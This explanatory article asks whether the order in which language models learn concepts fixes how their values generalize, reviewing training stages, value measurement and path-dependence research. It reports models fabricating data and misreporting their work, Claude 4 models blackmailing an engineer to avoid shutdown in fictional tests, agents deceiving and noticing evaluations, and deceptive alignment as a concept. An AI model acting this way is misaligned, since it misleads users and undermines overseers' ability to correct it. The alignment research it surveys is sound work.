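# Does the Order in Which an AI Model Learns Concepts Fix How Its Values Generalize?

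## How a language model is trained, and what counts as its concepts and values

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers train it on trillions of tokens in stages, with different material at each stage, and it learns some things before others. They want the finished model to act on values such as honesty and fairness, including in situations that no training example covered. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend, do not yet know whether the order of learning determines how the model applies those values.

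### The stages of training

A network's behaviour depends on its weights, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers that start out random. Training changes them by gradient descent. The training program feeds the network a batch of text and computes the loss, which for each token is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigned to it. The program then works out which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, and moves the weight a small step that way. In symbols, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the weights, L is the loss and η sets the size of the step. The slope ∇L(θ) depends on the current weights as well as the batch, so the same document can push a network one way early in training and another way later. This is why the order of the data can matter. Researchers call this sensitivity to order path dependence.

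Pretraining is the first stage of training and uses most of the data. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes pretraining for six openly released models. The team trained the largest on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text, in about 450,000 steps of roughly 34 million tokens each.

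Midtraining continues the same prediction task on a smaller, more carefully selected body of text. For K2-Horizon, this text consisted of long documents, reasoning, code, instruction following and records of AI agents at work. The term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, while *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the last part of pretraining. These two stages produce a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave reliably as an assistant.

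Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model still learns to predict tokens, but from conversations containing the responses the developers want. Preference optimization uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and shifts probability from the worse response to the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, which a person, program or second model scores, and the update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers often use one method to fix problems left by another. According to *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, supervised fine-tuning established the desired chat behaviour but left the models prone to endless repetition. Preference optimization then corrected the repetition, and reinforcement learning improved performance on tasks whose answers a program can check. The developers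 also drew a quarter of their fine-tuning tokens from earlier midtraining data so that the models would keep their existing abilities.

The proportions differ considerably between models. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives token counts for two other open models, Olmo 3 7B and SmolLM3. The table compares these with those for the largest K2-Horizon model.

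| Model | Pretraining | Midtraining | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon 375B | 15.1 trillion (87%) | 1.9 trillion (11%) | 0.33 trillion (2%) |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.93 trillion (97%) | 0.15 trillion (2%) | 0.045 trillion (1%) |
| SmolLM3 | 8 trillion (71%) | 3.2 trillion (28%) | 0.0375 trillion (0.3%) |

The K2-Horizon figure for post-training covers supervised fine-tuning only and leaves out the text that the model generated during reinforcement learning.

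Throughout training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints. Researchers can give the same test to successive checkpoints to find out roughly when an ability or a preference appeared. Most companies keep their checkpoints private, but the K2 Team released 380, and Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released every intermediate checkpoint they had kept, along with the training data. So much research on the course of training uses open models of modest size because their checkpoints are available.

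### Features, concepts and how to find them

As text passes through a network, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers. These numbers are the network's internal activity at that point. A feature is a property of the input that the network computes and stores in this activity, such as whether a sentence is in French. A concept is a feature, or a group of features, that the model can use across many contexts, like "harmful" or "honest".

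To look for a concept, researchers often train a linear probe. They record the activity *a* at one layer while the model processes many statements, some honest and some deceptive, and fit a weighted sum, *w·a + b*, whose sign separates the two groups. If the formula also separates statements not used in the fitting, the layer holds the distinction in an easily readable form. But the probe may have picked up something that tends to accompany deception in those statements, such as their length or tone, and even a probe that does detect deception can read out information that the network never uses.

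Researchers therefore also intervene on the model's activity. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) averaged the model's activity over responses that support a value and over responses that oppose it, then subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction in the space of possible activity, usually called a persona vector when it corresponds to a character trait. Adding a multiple of this direction to the activity while the model runs is called steering. *The Pain Axis* (2026), a study of pain-like states in language models, describes adding the vector at one layer for every new token processed while steering is active, in both the prompt and the model's output. If steering makes answers to unrelated questions more honest, the direction has a causal effect on behaviour, though the model may not rely on that direction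 when it isn't being steered.

### Knowing about a value, endorsing it and acting on it

Suppose a model works as a research assistant. It explains correctly what honesty is, with good examples, and says when asked that it would rather be honest than successful. A user then sends it a data file and asks for a report by the end of the day. The file is empty, and the model invents figures and presents them as measurements.

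A model can have a concept of honesty and endorse honesty without acting on it. For the question of learning order, only its actions settle whether it has the value, because a value here means a stable disposition to choose one kind of action over another. Liu and colleagues take a similar view, following the psychologist Milton Rokeach, who defined values as standards that guide action and observed that they show most clearly under challenge. If a model reports accurately when doing so has no drawback for it, that is little evidence of whether it values honesty.

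The empty file comes from *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026), which gave seven models 33 research tasks that no one could complete honestly. In one task, the file held nine column headings and no data. Claude 4.6 Sonnet reported that it had loaded 2,400 rows, then supplied vibration and temperature statistics and a maintenance schedule for machines that did not exist. All seven models generated synthetic data across the missing-data tasks, though they differed in whether they disclosed it. When the researchers removed the instructions pressing the models to finish, undisclosed fabrication fell from 20.6% to 3.2%, although the models made up data as often as before.

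*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared what models know about values, which values they endorse and how they act, using dilemmas drawn from Reddit posts. When four models were told to pick the action that best reflects a named value, they picked correctly 88.7% of the time on average. But when ten models filled in a standard values questionnaire, their answers had a correlation of only 0.32 with the values behind their choices in the dilemmas. The correlation for the 47 human participants was 0.41, so people show a similar gap.

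Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show, and *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models. Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, ranked 16 values by stated and by revealed preference for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The two rankings correlated negatively for both models (−0.12 and −0.32). Privacy ranked fourteenth in both models' stated preferences and first in their revealed preferences.

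Some of that disagreement comes from the method. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with 24 models and let them answer "equal" or "depends" when asked about values in the abstract. This filtered out half-hearted answers, and the correlation between stated values and choices for one large Llama model rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. The negative figures from 2025 therefore probably overstate how badly statements predict choices.

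*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner demonstration. The researchers taught models a fictional charter for assigning ships to trade routes, then fine-tuned them on 8,192 example decisions. One model saw only examples in which the charter and the highest profit pointed to the same ship. For another, they replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter. When the two later conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second 13%. In conversation, both models knew the charter about equally well and endorsed it at about the same rate, so talking to them would not have revealed which one would follow it.

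### Measuring how values generalize

Value generalization is the way a model's choices carry over to situations that its value-related training did not cover. It can fail even when the new situation differs in a way that seems trivial to a person. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's safety training for its Claude 4 models consisted almost entirely of chat, which had been enough when people mostly chatted with models. But in fictional scenarios where the models could send emails and use other tools, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers concluded that the models fell back on expectations formed in pretraining where the safety training had left a gap.

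Liu and colleagues measured this carry-over. They fine-tuned models on one value at a time and scored, from 0 to 1, how far each model's choices favoured every other value before (*a*) and after (*a′*). When the score rises, generalization is (*a′ − a*)/(1 − *a*), the share of the remaining distance to 1 that training closed; when it falls, the drop is divided by *a*. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted these effects (a rank correlation of 0.05), while similarity between the models' internal directions for those values did considerably better (0.45). How a model has learned to relate two values therefore seems to matter more than how similar their descriptions are, though even the better predictor leaves most of the variation unexplained.

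All such figures rest on some way of observing choices, and researchers mainly use three.

The easiest way to measure a model's values is to give it a written dilemma and make it choose between two options. In one that Minder and colleagues describe, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them to keep the drug available. Researchers can compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two options without waiting for it to write an answer. This makes the method usable on base models and small models, so much of the research on timing relies on it. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, wrote 4,174 questions of this kind and asked each in eight formats, because wording and the order of the options can affect the result. To check generalization, they kept 1,503 of the questions separate from the material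 they used to write training documents. The method's weakness is that the model has to pick one of the two options. When Mahajan and colleagues also allowed "depends" in the dilemmas, some models chose it or "equal" almost every time, and the apparent ranking of their values disappeared. A written dilemma also doesn't show whether the model would notice the fabrication on its own.

Free conversation comes closer to ordinary use. Researchers let the model write what it likes, and a second model or a person grades the result. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) adapts this to test honesty. It pressures the model to assert something false, then asks about the same fact three times without pressure, and counts a lie only if the answer given under pressure conflicts with the others. This separates dishonesty from ignorance, which a simple accuracy test cannot do. But a model can do well in conversation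 just by talking well, and the two ship-dispatching models would have seemed equal on such a test. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) reports, from 4,941 scenarios, that models' dialogue departs from their stated values even when they first reason explicitly about those values.

Tests in which a model uses tools to carry out a task come closest to the choice that matters. In *Trilemma* (2026), by Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, AI agents represented the employees of a simulated company when work was assigned. Two of the employees privately refused to work with a certain colleague. Of 135 agents that pursued this wish, 107 gave false or misleading reasons for it, though nobody had told them to deceive. However, the agents often remarked in their reasoning that they might be in a test, so they may act differently in real use. It can also be hard to tell dishonesty from incompetence.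 *Into the Unknown* (2026) found false claims of completed work in 68 of 135 research submissions by AI agents, but some of those agents may have lost track of what they had done. Base models usually cannot be tested this way because they do not follow instructions reliably enough.

Any of these measures becomes uninformative if developers train on it. Kutasov and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on scenarios much like those in their blackmail test lowered its score on that test but did not reduce misconduct in separate audits.

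### The question, and what hangs on it

Suppose developers train two models on the same material, but one gets its texts about honesty near the beginning and the other near the end. Afterwards, both can explain honesty and profess it. Will they treat the empty data file differently if neither was trained on such a case, and will the difference survive further training? Developers care because the answer determines when they have to teach values. Minder and colleagues worry that values taught only after pretraining may be a "thin overlay" on habits the model already has. If that is right, a developer who discovers a flaw in a finished model's honesty may have to return to pretraining, the most expensive stage. For the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues put pretraining and midtraining at about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 processors, and post-training at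 about nine. If timing matters little, those nine days are enough to teach the value and to correct it if it turns out wrong.

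## What it would mean for learning order to fix later generalization

If the two models that read their honesty texts at different times treat the empty data file differently, the difference could be due to chance. It could also be real but disappear after a day of fine-tuning, or it could outlast any further training the developer can pay for. Each case calls for a different response, so the claim that order matters needs to be more precise.

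### Three strengths of the claim

Let *D* be a fixed set of training documents, and let *p* and *q* be two orders for presenting them. Let *A(p)* and *A(q)* be the models produced by training in each order. Let *B* measure how a model behaves on value choices that *D* did not cover, such as the share of new dilemmas in which it picks the honest option.

Two runs with the same plan differ somewhat if they use different seeds, the random numbers that set the starting weights and the fine shuffling of the documents. Order has an effect if *B(A(p))* and *B(A(q))*, each averaged over many seeds, differ by more than this random variation can explain.

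If the difference remains after both models receive the same further training, *F*, it is a lasting order effect, at least with respect to *F*. The strongest claim is that order fixes the behaviour, meaning that the difference remains after every *F* that costs much less than the original training, including training designed to remove it. The cost limit is necessary because a developer can always remove an order effect by retraining the model from scratch.

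A model with one weight, *w*, shows how an order effect can fail to last. The weight starts at 0, each training example is a number, and at every step *w* moves halfway to the example. With the order (0, 1), *w* stays at 0 and then moves to 0.5. With the order (1, 0), it moves to 0.5 and then back to 0.25. The data are the same, so the gap of 0.25 is an order effect. But if training then continues in both cases on any further examples, the same ones in the same order, each step halves the gap, and after ten steps it is about 0.0002.

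This is a recency effect. The last example has a weight of one half in the result and the one before it has a weight of one quarter, whatever the examples are. What the model learned earlier doesn't change how it learns from later examples.

For the gap to last, earlier learning has to change the effect of later training. Suppose further training pushes *w* up to 1 whenever it is above 0.4 and down to 0 whenever it is below. The two models then end at 1 and 0, and more of the same training keeps them there. But order still has not fixed the result if the developer can add a few strong examples that move *w* across 0.4.

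In pretraining, the overall loss varies very little between seeds. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports the standard deviation of the final loss across five 300-million-parameter models per condition: 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied and 0.0082 when both did. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 pretraining runs to an existing family of small models and found highly consistent training across seeds, apart from a few outlier runs. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which drew on the same runs, suggests that data order may add somewhat more variation than the starting weights.

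Fine-tuning on small datasets is much less predictable. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) used separate seeds for weights and data order, and on two small datasets the worst seeds of both kinds produced models that were more likely to fail than to beat random guessing. *Testing the Assumptions of Active Learning for Translation Tasks with Few Samples* (2026) shuffled ten sets of training examples ten times each and found large variance from shuffling alone. Researchers who fine-tune only one model per order could therefore easily mistake a lucky shuffle for an order effect.

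### What else can look like an order effect

Moving texts about honesty to a different part of training usually changes something else as well.

| What changes along with order | How it can mislead | How to control it |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | One model sees more honesty texts in total | Use the same documents the same number of times |
| Spacing | One model gets the texts in a block and the other gets them spread out | Move the block without stretching it |
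| Recency | The texts seen last have extra influence | End both runs with the same long stretch of other text |
| Learning rate | The same text moves the weights further when the steps are larger | Use equal step sizes in both positions, and repeat with other schedules |
| "Early only" or "throughout" | A model taught from start to finish has also seen the texts late, and often more of them | Compare early-only and late-only training with equal totals |

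Curriculum experiments add a further problem, because stopping a curriculum partway leaves out the hardest documents, which changes the selection of documents as well as their order. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) separated the two effects by shuffling the documents a model had seen before its best checkpoint and training again. The shuffled selection did better than ordinary random training, and the ordered version did better still, so selection explained only part of the gain. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) held the documents fixed and added a reversed curriculum. If a curriculum helps only because it groups similar documents, the reverse order should help about as much. For a curriculum based on the variety of verbs in a text, reversing the order removed much of the gain.

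The learning rate is harder to deal with because developers normally lower it during training. In the one-weight example, if the first step moves *w* all the way to the first example, the second moves it halfway to the second, the third moves it a third of the way to the third, and so on, then *w* is always the average of the examples so far. An average doesn't depend on order, so both orders of 0 and 1 end at 0.5. A shrinking learning rate can therefore hide an order effect that would show up with a constant one.

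In *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability*, Chen (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on the same problems under two incompatible answer conventions, varying only the order. Among eight orders that mixed or alternated the conventions, the share of correct answers that used the second convention varied by 22 percentage points with a constant learning rate but only 4 with a shrinking one. Teaching one convention completely before the other still had a large effect under the shrinking rate, with 87% of correct answers following the convention taught last. This last effect also appeared in a second model, but some of the finer results did not.

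In the same experiments, the share of problems the model could solve under one convention or the other stayed nearly constant across twelve orders, while the convention it preferred changed drastically. A test of ability that accepted either answer would have missed this effect, so *B* has to measure what the model chooses. When Chen marked the required convention in the prompt, the effect of order almost disappeared. Order mattered mainly when the prompt left the choice open, as is often the case when a model meets a new moral case.

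The learning-rate schedule can reverse which order works better. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports more than 250 runs that tested when to add a fixed amount of specialized text, mostly mathematics, to continued pretraining. When the learning rate fell throughout, models predicted mathematical text better if the specialized text came earlier, mixed with web text, but when the rate stayed constant, they did better if it all came at the end. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) describes a similar test with ten models, each given the same 5 billion high-quality tokens in a different tenth of training. The best position depended on the learning-rate schedule and was not always the end. So if a study that uses only one schedule finds that early honesty training works better, the reason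 may be the learning rate at that stage rather than the order itself.

### An experiment that would isolate order

*Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026) surveys how a network's history affects its training and proposes a design called branch-and-hold. Researchers train a model to a chosen point, save its complete state and make two copies. They change one thing in one copy for a limited stretch, then continue training both in the same way. To test the effect of order, they give both copies the same batches during that stretch, but in a different order for each.

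Applied to honesty, the experiment would go as follows.

1. Copy the model at the chosen point, or before any training if the question is about the very beginning. The copies must include the optimizer's running averages of past gradients as well as the weights.
2. Train both copies on the same documents with a constant learning rate. One copy gets a block of honesty texts at the start of this stretch and the other gets the same block at the end.
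3. Train both on the same ordinary text in the same sequence, and measure *B* several times along the way.
4. Give both the same post-training and measure *B* again, preferably with tasks that the model carries out using tools.
5. Repeat everything with new seeds, using each seed for both orders.

The repeated measurements in step 3 distinguish recency from a lasting effect. A recency effect keeps shrinking towards zero as the shared training continues, while a lasting effect levels off above zero. The optimizer's averages also retain information about past gradients, but only briefly. At a common decay rate of 0.9, a past gradient's influence halves in about seven steps, and even at 0.999 it halves in about 700.

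Researchers should also probe the checkpoints to find out when each copy learned the concept of honesty, because the experiment controls the order of the data, while the claim is about the order in which the model learns concepts. If both copies learn the concept from ordinary web text at the same time, moving the honesty block does not test the claim.

A null result needs its own test, because a small experiment can miss a real difference. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis recommend at least five seeds for small experiments and three for expensive ones. They also recommend deciding in advance the largest difference that would count as negligible. Researchers can then report "no material difference" only if the whole confidence interval falls within that margin. With three seeds, the interval will often be too wide to fit.

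The choice of *F* matters too, and a longer *F* is not necessarily a stronger one. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained image classifiers from starting weights of different sizes. With plain gradient descent and a low learning rate, all of them fitted the training images almost perfectly, but their accuracy on new images differed by up to 26.5 percentage points. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 passes through the data hardly changed this gap. Raising the learning rate tenfold and penalizing large weights reduced it to 0.3 points. These experiments varied the starting weights, not the order of the data, but differences caused by order may also survive long, gentle training and disappear under a stronger method, so testing one kind of further training cannot establish that order fixes a behaviour.

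A model can also retain traces of the order in which it learned things, without any known effect on its choices. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on six sets of facts in succession, attaching the facts to invented names. A linear probe could then distinguish names in the first set from names in the last with over 90% accuracy. After 30 more passes through all six sets shuffled together, its accuracy was still about 63%, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers suggest that gradient descent creates no pressure to remove a distinction that does not interfere with the task.

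### Path dependence

Alignment researchers discussed these possibilities before anyone ran experiments on the timing of values. In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Hebbar and Hubinger (2022) described two extremes of path dependence, by which they meant sensitivity to any detail of training, including the order of the data. Their account is about circuits, connected parts of a network that together carry out a computation.

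Under maximum path dependence, the final model depends strongly on which circuits form early, and these vary from run to run. Training keeps the early circuits and builds on them, so a developer can inspect a half-trained model and predict what the finished model will be like. Under minimum path dependence, the order in which circuits form doesn't affect the final model. Training often replaces old circuits with better ones, so an early inspection may be useless.

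Three diagrams illustrate the possibilities. In one, a network learns features A and B in either order and arrives at the same final model. In another, A helps feature C form and B helps feature D form, but a network cannot have both C and D. An early intervention can then decide the outcome, unless training continues long enough for the network to move from one end state to the other. In the post's example, C goes with corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction, and D with deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well in training while pursuing other goals. The third diagram starts the same way, but a new component, E, appears late and destroys both C and D. Until then the network looks path-dependent, and a developer who found C would be wrongly reassured.

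Hebbar and Hubinger also suggested why each might happen. An early feature that already predicts the data fairly well leaves little error to correct, so the gradient may become too weak to build a better alternative. Some circuits are hard to learn because they need many components that are useless until all of them are in place. There may also be several stable ways of dividing the world into categories. Learning order might instead have little effect because grokking wipes out early circuits, because the data leave only one good set of categories, or because a network with so many weights nearly always has an easy route from one solution to another. They took no firm position on which picture is right, and suggested only as a hypothesis that all these properties go together.

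In one of several objections from readers, Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of networks, pointed to induction heads, the parts of a language model that continue a repeated sequence by finding what followed last time. They form at around the same point in training across a range of model sizes and architectures, which is good evidence that some abilities don't arrive in a random order. But if every model learns two things in the same order, comparing those models can't show what changing the order would do.

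Robert Kirk doubted that there is one answer for all of machine learning. He argued that some training processes are clearly path-dependent, citing the 2020 fine-tuning experiments. To show that a process is not path-dependent, he said, researchers would have to show that two models behave alike on practically every input. Hubinger agreed that path dependence probably varies and added that developers could treat it as something to adjust. This seems right, given how much the learning-rate schedule changed Chen's results.

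Another exchange was about what counts as path dependence. One commenter on *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* would have bet on "basically no path dependence" for most current architectures, because training runs replicate well. Another replied with an experiment in which a toy network was trained with a penalty on large weights for about 100 steps, then without it. The early penalty left a distinctive pattern of classification that persisted for at least 5,000 steps. The first commenter accepted that a deliberate intervention could probably do this but would not call it path dependence, since ordinary random variation would almost never produce it. Deliberate interventions are the relevant case for value training, because developers choose the data order. But the experiment changed the training objective, not the data order, so it shows only that the effect of an early intervention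 can last.

*Same features, different encodings*, a later conference presentation, directly compared networks that reached a solution through grokking with networks that learned steadily, on three small tasks. Both kinds of network learned the same features but encoded them differently. None of the tasks involved anything like a value.

### The proposal to teach values from the start

*From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) makes the clearest case for early value training. It argues that current practice adds values to a model after its patterns of reasoning have formed, and that this is why users can so easily get around the model's safeguards. It suggests that the window for deep alignment "may already have closed" by the time post-training begins.

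Their alternative, "model raising", would rewrite the pretraining data in five ways. The text would take the perspective of a single "I", present information as that person's experience, and include conversations in which the "I" takes part. It would also progress from simple to complex material and reflect a chosen set of values "from training token 1 onward". To learn honesty, for example, the model would start with simple definitions, then move to historical cases of corruption and their consequences, and finally to dilemmas in journalism, medicine and law. Aydin and colleagues expect that knowledge, skills and values would then be much harder to separate, and that harmful traits would develop less easily.

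They acknowledge that developers would have to commit to a set of values at the start, that the resulting base model would be harder to adapt to other purposes, and that other language models would have to rewrite an enormous amount of text. They also accept that the method might work only as an extra layer of protection alongside post-training.

The article is a proposal and contains no experiments. Even if a trial of the whole package succeeded, it would not show that order was responsible, because the package also changes the content of the data, its point of view and probably the amount of moral text. "From token 1 onward" also means throughout training, so the values would appear in the data at the end as well as at the start. *Synthetic persona pretraining alignment from token zero* describes an attempt to apply a similar idea.

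### The argument in four steps

Behind proposals of this kind is an argument that order determines how values generalize. It has four premises.

1. Developers can change the order in which a model learns concepts by changing its training data.
2. The concepts a model learns first shape how it represents later material.
3. This early structure survives later training.
4. Concepts related to values behave in the same way, and they govern what the model chooses in new situations.

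If all four are true, a model that learns about honesty before, say, persuasion or commercial success will represent those topics differently from a model that learns them in the reverse order. It will also act differently when a new case involves both honesty and the other topic, and ordinary post-training will not remove the difference.

Each premise can fail separately. Networks may learn simple and frequent patterns first regardless of how developers arrange the data. An early concept may speed up later learning without changing the result. Later training may replace early structure, as in Hebbar and Hubinger's diagram with the late component E. A model may also have a well-developed early concept of honesty that has little influence on its actions, like the ship-dispatching model that had learned its charter but acted for profit.

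The strength of the argument's conclusion depends on how much later training the early structure survives. Without the premise that it survives, the other premises show at most that learning order affects the freshly trained model. If the structure survives ordinary post-training, the effect is lasting. Order fixes how values generalize only if the structure survives every corrective method the developer can practically use, which is a far more demanding condition.

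Order could affect values even if the argument fails, for example through recency alone. Experiments that place value texts earlier or later in training can therefore test the conclusion whatever the mechanism. The premises matter for predicting whether a result from a small model trained briefly will hold for a large model, on which few researchers can afford to repeat the experiment.

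## The order networks follow by themselves, and what a curriculum can change

A network trained on shuffled data learns some things before others, and different networks learn them in much the same order. The first premise of the argument is that developers can change the order in which a model learns concepts by changing its training data. A developer who wants a different order has to overcome the default one, so it helps to know what causes it.

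### Why strong patterns come first

The clearest explanation uses a network simple enough to solve with pen and paper. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) studied a network that receives the name of an item and predicts its properties. The network only multiplies its input by one layer of weights and then by a second. A single layer could make the same predictions but would learn them differently.

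An example adapted from theirs has four items, each with five properties. A canary and a salmon both move, eat, have eyes and have a heart, but only the canary flies and only the salmon swims. An oak and a rose both have roots, leaves, seeds and chlorophyll, but only the oak has bark and only the rose has petals.

A standard procedure, singular value decomposition, splits this table of items and properties into independent patterns. Each pattern is a contrast between items and has a strength, *s*. In the contrast between animals and plants, each animal has a weight of ½ and each plant −½. Each property's total is the sum of the weights of the items that have it. This total is 1 for each of the four shared animal properties, −1 for each of the four shared plant properties, and ½ or −½ for each of the four individual properties. The strength is the square root of the sum of the squares of these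 totals, √(8 × 1 + 4 × ¼) = 3.

For the contrast between canary and salmon, the weights are 1/√2 and −1/√2. The shared properties cancel, leaving only flying and swimming, so the strength is √(½ + ½) = 1. The contrast between oak and rose has the same strength. The broad distinction is three times as strong as the fine ones because more properties vary with it.

Let *a* be the amount of a pattern that the network has learned so far, which rises from almost 0 to *s*. Since the signal passes through two layers, *a* is the product of two weights, *u* and *v*. Gradient descent changes *u* in proportion to *v*(*s* − *a*), and *v* in proportion to *u*(*s* − *a*). If both start out small and equal, it follows that

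τ · d*a*/d*t* = 2*a*(*s* − *a*),

where τ is a constant that gets larger as the learning rate gets smaller. Growth depends both on how much the network has already learned and on how much is left. Learning therefore starts slowly, speeds up and slows down again, which gives an S-shaped curve:

*a*(*t*) = *s* · e^(2*st*/τ) / (e^(2*st*/τ) − 1 + *s*/*a*₀),

where *a*₀ is the starting value. Getting from a tiny value ε to within ε of *s* takes a time of about (τ/*s*) · ln(*s*/ε). The logarithm changes little, so the time is roughly inversely proportional to the strength. With ε = 0.01, the pattern of strength 3 takes 1.9τ and the pattern of strength 1 takes 4.6τ.

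| Time, in units of τ | Animals and plants (*s* = 3) | Canary and salmon (*s* = 1) | Either pattern in a one-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 3% | 39% |
| 1 | 57% | 7% | 63% |
| 1.5 | 96% | 17% | 78% |
| 2 | over 99% | 36% | 86% |
| 3 | over 99% | 80% | 95% |
| 4 | over 99% | 97% | 98% |

The last column shows that the order depends on having two layers. In a one-layer network, the growth rate doesn't depend on what the network has already learned, and all patterns approach their full strength together.

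At 1.5τ the two-layer network separates animals from plants almost perfectly but barely distinguishes the canary from the salmon. It therefore predicts "flies" for the salmon with a value of about 0.4, where 1 would be a definite yes, and this value later falls to 0. Saxe and colleagues compare such temporary errors to those of children who believe that worms have bones. They also showed that broad distinctions are stronger than fine ones whenever the data have a tree-like structure, and that a two-layer network learns the broad ones first. Earlier simulations of a more realistic, nonlinear network had produced the same sequence, with animals and plants separating first, then birds and fish, and finally individual species.

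The derivation assumes very small starting weights, uncorrelated inputs, and a learning rate so low that the network sees many examples before its weights move noticeably. Because learning is this slow, shuffling the examples makes no difference, and a developer can change the learned order only by changing how strong each pattern is in the data at different times. While *a* is small, its logarithm grows at a rate of 2*s*/τ, so a pattern's progress depends on the strength it has accumulated so far. To teach the difference between canaries and salmon before the difference between animals and plants, the developer would have to do more than put a few texts about birds first; they would have to leave out the plants for about 2.3τ, the time the weaker pattern needs to become half learned.

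Simplicity bias is the wider tendency of networks to learn simpler functions first. It appears in many kinds of network, but *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that "simple" often has no precise meaning. It does have one in the linear network, where the patterns learned first are those that account for most of the data.

### Different networks share an order

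If the order comes from the data and from gradient descent in general, networks with different random seeds should learn the same examples first. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, tested this by training many copies of the same network and measuring, at each pass through the data, the share of copies that classified each example correctly. Most shares were close to 0 or 1, whereas they would have clustered around the average accuracy if the copies had learned independently. Nearly all copies got a given example wrong until some point in training, and soon afterwards nearly all got it right.

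This held for 27 copies of an image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and for 100 copies of a text classifier that assigned programming questions to 20 topics. It also held across designs. The researchers scored each image by how early the copies learned it. The correlation between scores was 0.97 for two modern designs, ResNet-50 and DenseNet, and 0.87 for ResNet-50 and the older, much less accurate AlexNet. ResNet-50 first learned the images that AlexNet could learn, then learned others. Even copies trained on separate parts of the same dataset learned the test images in almost the same order.

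But the agreement disappeared on some artificial data. Different copies of a network learned the examples in different orders when trained on striped patches in 12 overlapping classes or on points drawn from two heavily overlapping clouds. The same happened with photographs of small mammals given random labels, which the networks could memorize but not generalize from. So gradient descent doesn't automatically produce a shared order. This fits the linear theory, in which nothing determines the order of patterns that are equally strong. The data alone don't determine the order either, since AdaBoost, a non-neural method, learned photographs in a rather different order from the networks (a correlation of 0.35).

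For language models, the best evidence comes from Michaelov, Levy and Bergen's *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025). They examined over 1,400 checkpoints of models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, trained on two different bodies of text. The models included transformers, the usual design for language models, and two alternatives, Mamba and RWKV. At each checkpoint, they compared the probabilities the model gave to words with probabilities based on simple counts of how often each word appears overall and how often it appears after the previous one, two, three or four words.

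Every model went through the same phases. Its predictions first came closest to word frequency, then to counts of word pairs, then of triples, moving away from the shorter counts as they approached the longer ones. The researchers also trained 18 small models of their own, with six seeds for each of the three designs. From step 80 onwards, these models' word probabilities correlated with one another at 0.93 or higher, across both seeds and designs.

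Liu, Sun and colleagues studied skills that are somewhat closer to concepts than word counts are. They tested ten models from four families on 91 small tasks, such as copying a word, turning a verb into its "-ing" form, naming a country's capital and drawing a simple logical conclusion, and recorded when each model first reached a fixed accuracy on each task. The models learned copying first, then simple changes to words, then tasks that required knowledge, such as translation, and finally the harder and combined tasks. Across the 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between these orders averaged 0.81 and never fell below 0.64. Two models with very different training data, one mostly natural language and the other rich in code, had a correlation of 0.87.

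This agreement depends on how the researchers defined learning. When they counted a task as learned once a model reached a certain fraction of its own best performance, the correlations dropped substantially. They prefer the fixed threshold because a weak model can get near its own best score without being able to do the task. That is reasonable, but it means the shared order is the order in which models become able to do each task, not the order in which they finish learning it.

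Some of the tasks were combinations of others, such as turning a verb into its "-ing" form and then putting it in capitals. In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task appeared no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 cases it appeared before one of them, and in three before both. So a model usually can't learn a skill before its components, which limits what a developer can rearrange.

All of these language models learned from mixed text that was not deliberately ordered from easy to hard. On the poster for their study, Michaelov and colleagues note that all the models follow the same trajectory and ask, "but must they?" Answering this requires experiments that change the order of the data.

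### Easy first, hard first or shuffled

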